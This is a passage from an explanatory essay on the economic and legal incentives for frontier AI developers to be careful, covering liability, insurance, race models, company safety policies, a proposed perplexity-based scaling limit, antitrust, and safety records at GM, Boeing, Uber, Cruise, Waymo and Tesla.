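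Four nonprofit groups also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over break-ins and similar incidents. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order, not compensation. Such an order could make the companies behave more safely without making them bear more of the cost of harm.

Victims might win more often if courts adopted a rule that Ramakrishnan proposes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Under this rule, if a model did something closely analogous to a serious crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would raise q in the formula.

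But Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that studies a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. Skipping tests altogether is also risky, because courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as a sign of negligence. The safest legal strategy may be to run only the tests that everyone else runs. Liability could then make companies more willing to withhold systems they know are hazardous, but less likely to discover the hazards in the first place.

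### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan interviews Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. His proposal relies on punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would also charge the company for the disaster it had risked. Weil also wants strict liability for training and deploying dangerous systems, so that victims wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless.

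In Filan's example, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, a figure Filan takes from American regulators, the company has created about $81 billion of expected harm for which nobody could collect full damages.

Courts would spread this sum over the smaller accidents that victims can sue for. If the system was expected to cause ten of them, each would carry $8.1 billion in punitive damages, which a very large company could pay. But if there was only a 1% chance of even one such accident, the award would have to be $8.1 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. So the proposal works best when many smaller accidents are likely to come before a catastrophe, and poorly when few or none are.

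Current American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. An $8.1 billion punitive award would be 810 times compensation of $10 million. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, after hearing experts who disagree. Weil replies that their estimates can be rough, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

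Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore set the highest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A court would need to understand the AI system quite well to identify those accidents.

### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman wants to make more money available after a catastrophe. If a frontier company couldn't pay for all the damage it had done, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies contributing more. This resembles the shared layer of the nuclear scheme, although Friedman models it on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

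Suppose five companies are worth $1 trillion each, and one causes $10 trillion of harm. With q = 0.5, the industry would bear 25% of the expected harm instead of 5%. But the company that caused it would still bear only 5%, since it can't lose more than it has. Its competitors would bear the other 20%, so the extra safety would have to come from the pressure they put on it. Friedman suggests competitors might demand outside audits or share safety technology, with an exemption from competition law if necessary.

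One worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else pays for part of the damage. Friedman's main remedy is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. But he thinks it may sometimes be better to keep that company in business, such as when it is close to a major safety breakthrough. Its competitors' payments could then count as a loan to it. He also argues that companies already take risks at other people's expense when they can't pay the full damages, and that competitors are better placed than the public to object.

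Measuring risk is harder. Friedman suggests estimating it from computing power, the number of parameters and AI revenue, among other things. These mostly measure size, so a company that doubled its safety staff would owe the same amount. He also acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding companies liable. If q is close to zero, drawing on five companies' money instead of one's adds almost no deterrence.

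### What insurers can demand

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because an insured company no longer pays the full cost of an accident. But the insurer pays the rest, so it has a reason to demand safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers inspect customers, make them pay part of each loss, charge riskier ones more, and refuse to cover those without certain precautions.

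Suppose a company has to insure itself for $10 billion against an accident with a 1% chance of happening each year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair price would be $100 million a year. If the company halved the risk, it would save $50 million a year, even if no accident ever occurred. But the insurer must be able to tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk, and nobody has records of past frontier AI catastrophes to use in estimating either. Insurers in other industries have also failed to match prices to risk, sometimes because they undercharged to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

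Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, since market pressure already does more to prevent ordinary product accidents. Companies also have the least reason to insure against these catastrophes voluntarily, because they would pay premiums mainly to cover damages that they could never have paid anyway. Trout therefore wants to require the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. He works for an AI insurance company, though he says it didn't fund the research.

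Even compulsory insurance would leave most of the damage from a very large catastrophe uncovered. Weil told Filan in 2024 that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, which is 0.1% of a $10 trillion disaster.

Some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. From January 2026, insurers could also use standard exclusions that the data company Verisk wrote for generative AI. A few specialist insurers, including Trout's employer, do sell AI cover, mostly to businesses that use or build on AI models.

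Frontier developers have found it difficult to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one source put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. Trout's proposal would ban such captives because the developer would in effect be inspecting itself.

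## What does competition do to a company that wants to be careful?

A developer that delays a model for more testing may see a competitor release a similar one first. Competition doesn't always work against safety, as Tsoy's travel agencies showed. But frontier model developers also compete on speed, and safety work takes time.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe responsible development as a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful than the rest. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its competitors fall behind and cut theirs to catch up. They end up in roughly the same positions as before, with riskier products.

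Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they generally don't cut back on safety to beat their rivals. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive in older industries. They expected those pressures to be weaker for AI.

### When trust is enough

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or hurry. Being careful means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and careful companies can still compete on price and quality. The table uses invented numbers to show what each expects to earn in billions of dollars, with A's earnings first.

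| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A hurries | 14, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A earns 10 by being careful too and 14 by hurrying. If B hurries, A earns 2 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both hurry and earn 5 each, when they could have earned 10 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

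Trust doesn't help here. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will be careful. Askell and colleagues assume that A will be careful if it expects to earn more that way:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 14p + 5(1 − p)

This is false for every value of p. Even if A were certain that B would keep its promise to be careful, A would earn more by breaking its own.

Now suppose customers care enough about safety that a company earns only 8, instead of 14, by hurrying while its competitor is careful. The inequality then holds whenever p is above 0.6, so two companies that trust each other more than 60% will both be careful. If they trust each other only 50%, they will both hurry, although neither would gain by hurrying if the other were careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

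Other changes to the payoffs also help. If a company that was careful alone earned 4 instead of 2, the trust required in the stag hunt would fall from 60% to about 33%. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a fine of more than $4 billion for hurrying would make being careful the better choice whatever the other company did. Fines and lawsuits can therefore protect careful companies from their competitors as well as punish careless ones.

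Companies also face the same competitors repeatedly. Suppose each developer is careful until the other hurries, and then hurries forever. In the original table, A would gain 4 once by hurrying and lose 5 in every later round. Ignoring interest, A would stay careful if each round had at least a 45% chance of being followed by another.

That promise works only if A can see what B is doing. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, since safety work comes in degrees and a company may neglect it without meaning to. They also warn that very fast progress would make competition more like a single round, because one company might gain a decisive lead before the others could retaliate.

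### A race in which everyone can lose

The companies in the table lose only money. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied how much risk teams would still take in a race where a disaster would make every team lose everything it values.

In one model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of care, k, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability k and otherwise causes a disaster.

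Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team wins, and if e is 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its care by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a competitor is worth k × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

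ke/μ = 1/n, so k = μ/(en)

with k never going above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose k = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

Knowledge changes what the teams do. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses k = Δ/e, up to 1. Putting μ = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these risks of disaster:

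| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all of these cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions. The extra risk the teams take doesn't change their order in the race.

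In this model, less enmity between teams always means less risk. More teams usually means more risk, but when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. For example, when the relative importance of capability (μ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

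The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has only one race and one winner, and leaves out customers, courts, regulators and any benefit from a reputation for safety. Like Grace's example of the 1% risk, it suggests that fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to make executives careful. But the highest risks in the table arise only if a team considers its competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe, which is hard to believe of executives who think the catastrophe would kill them.

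### One wrong judgement out of five

A company can also release a hazardous system when nobody is racing and every company means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

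Suppose five companies have built similar hazardous systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe and releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. With ten companies, it would be 65%. A company that judges its own system correctly still faces a 34% chance that at least one of the other four will release.

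Under the principle of conformity in the paper's title, people in this position should give weight to what the group would decide. If three of the five companies had to agree before any of them could release, the chance of a release would fall from 41% to below 1%. A vote helps only if the companies make different mistakes. If they all ran the same tests and the same flaw misled them all, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

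A post on the forum LessWrong, *rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, objects that the curse doesn't apply to everyone who can act alone, because rational people allow for their own fallibility. The post suggests that some firms already do. In the example, a company whose tests found no danger could ask why its four competitors had held back. If their tests had found danger, everyone's tests were right 90% of the time, and the company had initially thought danger and safety equally likely, the odds that its system is hazardous would be 729 to 1.

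But the company would have to know that the others had finished similar systems and withheld them because they found a danger. Companies often keep such things secret. A company might also assume that the others were behind and hurry to use its lead.

### Competitors in the safety policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It also said it would check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

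A company might argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger if a competitor has already released a similar one. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one. It makes less sense for accidents and misalignment, because each system can fail by itself. If two systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, releasing the second raises the total risk from 5% to almost 10%.

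OpenAI had made a different promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This doesn't contradict the 2025 clause, because the promise concerns a careful competitor and the clause concerns a careless one. But a company has to decide which kind of competitor it is facing, and it has a financial interest in that decision.

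Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop on their own, less careful ones will set the pace. The change roughly fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows its position takes more care the further ahead it is.

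In the first payoff table, Anthropic would be refusing an outcome in which it earns 2 and its competitor earns 14. Refusing may well be the right decision for Anthropic, and even for the public if the competitor is reckless. It also gives other companies less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which lowers p for all of them.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* then called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that this appeal "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", a line the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, though critics could call that hypocrisy.

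### Why companies might hold back anyway

Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assume that being first is worth at least a moderate amount, but acknowledge that this may be false. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, a company loses less by waiting, and its competitors have less to gain from rushing.

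Safety can also bring in money, at least where customers notice the danger. If customers pay more for a system they trust, the extra revenue offsets some of what a company loses by being careful when its competitors are not.

Companies consist of people, many of whom care about what their products do. To examine something like a worst case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies want only profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. For example, a manager who expects every competitor to cut corners has a reason to cut them first.

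Competitors have already cooperated on safety to some extent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) mentions a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated alignment together, and an information-sharing agreement within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. These arrangements can make dangers easier to find, but they don't oblige any company to take the commercially costly step of holding back a model.

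### Pachocki's common limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued for such an obligation. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* describes a September 2026 essay in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared safety requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments or international organisations. He said OpenAI was prepared to hold off on further scaling when necessary, but didn't announce an immediate slowdown.

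Two months later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a number that companies could use to set a limit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity measures how well it does on text that it hasn't seen in training:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.7 means about 50%.

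The gap in scores looks small, but OpenAI's models gained important abilities as their scores fell. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

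He therefore wants developers to commit to not crossing a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Unlike a rule that depends on evaluations, such a limit would let developers stop before a dangerous ability appeared, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

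But perplexity measures only the first stage of training, called pretraining. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress. This is presumably why Pachocki mentions other measurements, but he doesn't say how to combine them.

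Companies are also difficult to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft was able to publish a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might have to report their scores per byte of text and agree on new test data.

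His announcement is a small example of the reciprocity that Askell and colleagues hoped for. OpenAI gave its competitors a clearer picture of its progress, and one of them responded in kind. In the race model, such openness can lower or raise the risk. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 42% risk, compared with 56% if each knows only its own. At full enmity, openness doesn't reduce the risk, and if capability matters more (a higher μ), it increases the risk. The model leaves out the main benefit Pachocki hopes for, that companies could check whether the others were keeping to a limit.

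Nobody has agreed to a limit yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki hadn't said what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that it is also unclear who would verify the companies' measurements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea of limits. In Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he connects it with the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement in which OpenAI and five other technology companies promised to develop safety standards.

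### Would a joint pause be legal?

Antitrust law prohibits companies from conspiring against their customers. If all the airlines agreed to fly fewer planes, fares would rise, so courts treat agreements to restrict output with great suspicion. An agreement among AI developers to delay their best models could look similar.

Felstead lists several kinds of cooperation, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. The pause is the most obvious way out of a race, but it also most resembles a restriction of output. Sharing information can also cause legal trouble if it reveals commercial plans. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together, even if they would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

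AI companies that agree to limit a dangerous kind of model might violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe structures. The court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a temporary limit on one kind of model would leave them free to compete on everything else, but they would be taking a legal risk.

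There are also reasons to keep the law strict. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American giants are scared of competition and would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. Even if he is right about their motives, the limit could still be useful, since a company that delays a dangerous model for selfish reasons still delays it. But companies that profit from a pause would have a reason to prolong it, or to set the limit where it hurts newcomers most.

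Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to create legal protection for genuine safety cooperation, modelled partly on existing rules for joint research. Without a change in the law, companies would have to rely on the administration choosing not to prosecute them, and state attorneys general and private companies could still bring antitrust cases.

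## How have companies in other dangerous industries behaved?

For about a century, car and aircraft manufacturers have sold products that can kill people. Economists have measured how much some of them lost when their products hurt people, and lawsuits and official inquiries have revealed what their employees knew beforehand. Frontier AI is too new to have a comparable record.

### How much a dangerous product costs its seller

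Economists usually estimate the loss from an accident or recall by taking the change in the company's share price when the news comes out and subtracting the share's normal daily gain. In one set of car recalls, the shares normally gained 0.07% a day but fell by 0.25% on the day of the announcement, so the recall seems to have cost shareholders about 0.32% of the shares' value. In principle, this figure covers everything that investors expect the company to lose, including repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

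*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to recalls of drugs and cars, and concluded that the sellers lost much more than it cost to repair or destroy the products. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) cites Jarrell and Peltzman's estimate that a company's value fell by twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Competitors lost value too, which fits Akerlof's idea that buyers judge a product partly by the average quality of similar products.

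A penalty of that size would give car makers a strong reason to prevent defects, but other economists soon disputed the finding. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such losses. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at beforehand. The company's shares fell by an average of 0.64% over the day of the announcement and the day before, then rose by 1.11% about a week later, more than making up the loss.

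Bromiley and Marcus admit the rebound may be a fluke. They found clear losses only in 1977 and 1978, when the federal regulator was so strict that car makers recalled more cars than they produced.

Managers might also fail to notice a loss that shows up only on average, since the share price rose in about four out of ten recalls. One of Ford's financial officers had noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a jury acquitted it in a trial over its Pinto car, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss and cut its dividend. He would have had little reason to conclude from this that investors punish unsafe cars.

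The Ford Pinto had a fuel tank that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, and federal investigators counted 27 deaths in the car. Fixing the tank would have cost between $11 and $23 a car in 1981 dollars. Ford was also in a hurry, and developed the car in 38 months instead of the usual 43. Bromiley and Marcus estimate that Ford gained $29 million to $55 million by skipping the repair and selling the car early. Lawsuits cost it $24 million to $34 million, so if they had been its only cost, Ford would have come out $5 million to $21 million ahead.

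But the government pressed Ford to recall the car in 1978. That changed the calculation, because a recall of 1.5 million cars cost between $34 million and $151 million. If I is the gain from selling the defective car after paying for lawsuits, C the cost of a recall and P the chance of one, selling it pays when

P < I / C

The minimum chance of a recall that would have made the repair worthwhile ranged from 4%, with the smallest gain and the most expensive recall, to 62%, with the largest gain and the cheapest recall. A regulator that can force a recall therefore helps a lot, but only if the company expects it to act.

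Crashes can lower an airline's share price. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, studied 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987. After the 34 crashes that they attributed to pilot error, the airline's shares fell by an average of about 2.3% in two days, or $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums explained at least a third of the loss. After the other 22 crashes, the loss was about half as large and could have been chance. They concluded that investors punish airlines only for accidents that are their own fault, though the difference in losses between the two groups is too small to be sure of that.

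The airline shareholders' $31 million loss is small compared with the harm. If a crash kills 50 people and each life is valued at $5.5 million, roughly today's official American figure converted to 1990 prices, the harm is $275 million. The shareholders' loss is about 11% of that. In the earlier safety-spending example, a company that bore that share of the harm would leave a risk of about 9%, nine times the risk left by a company that bore all the harm.

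Passengers also return quickly. For two weeks after a DC-10 airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it. Eight weeks after the crash, bookings were within 10% of their old level, and the share price of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had hardly moved. After a DC-10 crash in Chicago killed 273 people in 1979, by contrast, the company's shares had fallen by about 10% in four days, and by another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, grounded every DC-10. So part of the apparent penalty from customers may be a penalty from the regulator.

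### When the victims aren't customers

All these victims had bought the product or a ticket. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) looked at companies that had broken environmental laws, where most of the victims are not customers. These companies' shares fell by only about as much as they had to pay in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so they don't seem to have lost anything more from customers' reactions. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and found the same result, both in the repeat and with newer data.

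This is probably the most important result for AI, since much of the harm people fear from frontier models would fall on people who never bought them. If AI customers behave like the customers of polluting factories, a developer will bear only the share of that harm that courts and regulators make it pay for.

Even when customers do react to defects, companies' concern for their reputation offers limited protection. Jovanovic used recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. In his model, buyers take a defect as a sign that the company has been making too little effort, so they pay less until it has gone a while without another one. This gives companies some reason to try, but society gets only 26% of the benefit it would get if they made the best possible effort. He suggests taxing recalls and paying companies a steady subsidy between them, so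 that each defect would cost companies more.

The size of the penalty varies with the company and the product. Investors in meat producers lost an average of 1.15% when a recall involved a health hazard, according to Pork Business' *Meat and Poultry Recalls*. *The Liability of Good Reputation*, which covers American car recalls from 1975 to 1999, reports that highly regarded companies suffered more than others. This supports Klein and Leffler's view that a brand is something a company can lose. But the penalty was milder for companies with few equally reputable substitutes, and customers unhappy with a frontier AI developer have only a handful of others to choose from.

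### GM and the ninety-cent switch

In 2002 General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew by 2004 that some cars could stall this way. The following year GM rejected a better switch that would have cost about 90 cents more per car and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty repairs.

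GM's decision not to use a better ignition switch cost the company far more than it saved, though it looked sensible to people who counted only warranty repairs. GM eventually recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch. Better switches for all of them would have cost about $2.3 million, plus some new tooling, while GM paid more than $2.6 billion in penalties and settlements. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

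GM had an enormous financial incentive to replace the switch, but that incentive didn't influence the people who were deciding. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that engineers had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience. They apparently hadn't understood that the airbags wouldn't work in a stalled car. *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?* (Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen, 2018) says that GM's executives knew about the deadly part for over a decade, but Valukas reported that engineers and lawyers each knew some of the facts and that the most senior executives learned of the defect only shortly before the recall.

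In 2006 the GM engineer responsible for the ignition switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. For years afterwards, GM's investigators couldn't work out why only the older cars had the problem. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a 2010 crash in Georgia, took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM began the recall in February 2014, about ten years after its engineers first learned of the stalling. In 2007 the federal car safety regulator had considered investigating the airbags but decided against it.

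A lawsuit therefore succeeded where the company and the regulator had failed, though too late for most of the victims. Customers hardly reacted, and GM sold about 5% more cars in the United States in 2014 than the year before. Carberry and colleagues note that GM's shares fell by only 1.8% in a week that April, while Volkswagen's fell far more in 2015 after it admitted cheating on emissions tests. Their study of 345 cases of corporate misconduct in Europe found that investors react more strongly when the press reports clear, credible evidence that the company was to blame, which took a decade to emerge at GM.

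### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Few companies have stronger reasons to be careful than Boeing, so if concern for reputation protects people in any industry, it should do so in Boeing's case. Plane crashes make the news within hours, investigators usually find the cause, and Boeing's customers are airlines that keep buying aircraft over decades.

In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its best-selling A320 that would burn less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered large numbers of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it chose to put bigger engines on its old 737 because that would be quicker. It also promised airlines that pilots who could fly the existing 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training for the new one, the 737 MAX. It agreed to take $1 million off the price of each plane for Southwest Airlines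 if Southwest's pilots did need that training.

The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It acted on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful but didn't tell the FAA officials who were deciding on pilot training. They allowed the company to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

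One of Boeing's own tests had already revealed the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software went wrong, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing employees. This made some sense because they knew the aircraft far better than the government did, but they were checking the work of the company that paid them. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

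A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated soon afterwards that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 more people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, for 20 months in the United States.

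Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion, and it also lost many orders. If requiring simulator training had meant a $1 million discount on each of 200 planes, Boeing would have lost $200 million, or 1% of those direct costs. A manager who thought that skipping the training added less than a 1% chance of such a disaster could therefore have believed it was worth the risk. The saving was certain and would come soon, whereas a disaster seemed unlikely to the plane's designers.

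The loss didn't make Boeing reliably careful, either. In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air because Boeing's workers had removed the bolts that held it in place and not put them back.

### Did safety win the race to build self-driving cars?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more encouraging comparison, from the self-driving car industry, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They describe Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, as conservative and open about safety, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. When they wrote in 2025, Waymo was ahead, Uber had sold its unit, and Cruise was about to close. They argue that differences in safety helped cause these results.

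In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing, Uber had switched off the car's original automatic emergency braking, and the employee who was meant to supervise the car was watching a video. Arizona stopped Uber's tests within days. In 2020 Uber transferred its self-driving unit to a company called Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

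GM's Cruise lasted longer. In August 2023 California allowed it and Waymo to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. A few days later, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* argued at the time that self-driving cars would fail in new ways and that the public should get used to this. In October another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later admitted leaving the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

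Waymo continued to grow. In early 2026 it was selling more than 400,000 rides a week, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Researchers at the company compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. But in December 2025 it had to recall its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses.

These results partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, but four companies are too few to prove that safety made the difference. Waymo also had a head start of several years and Google's money. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding when it gave up on Cruise. In both of the clearest failures, a state government intervened before customers could leave. Without the suspension, Cruise might have recovered from the accident as quickly as airlines recover from crashes.

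Tesla is the hardest case for the claim that companies' incentives and routine testing can be relied on to prevent hazardous deployments. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, steered by its Autopilot software, drove into a truck crossing the road. He had kept his hands off the wheel for 37 of the 37½ minutes that Autopilot was on, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology, and Tesla described the software as in public beta, meaning that customers were helping to test it. More deaths followed, and in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over one of them.

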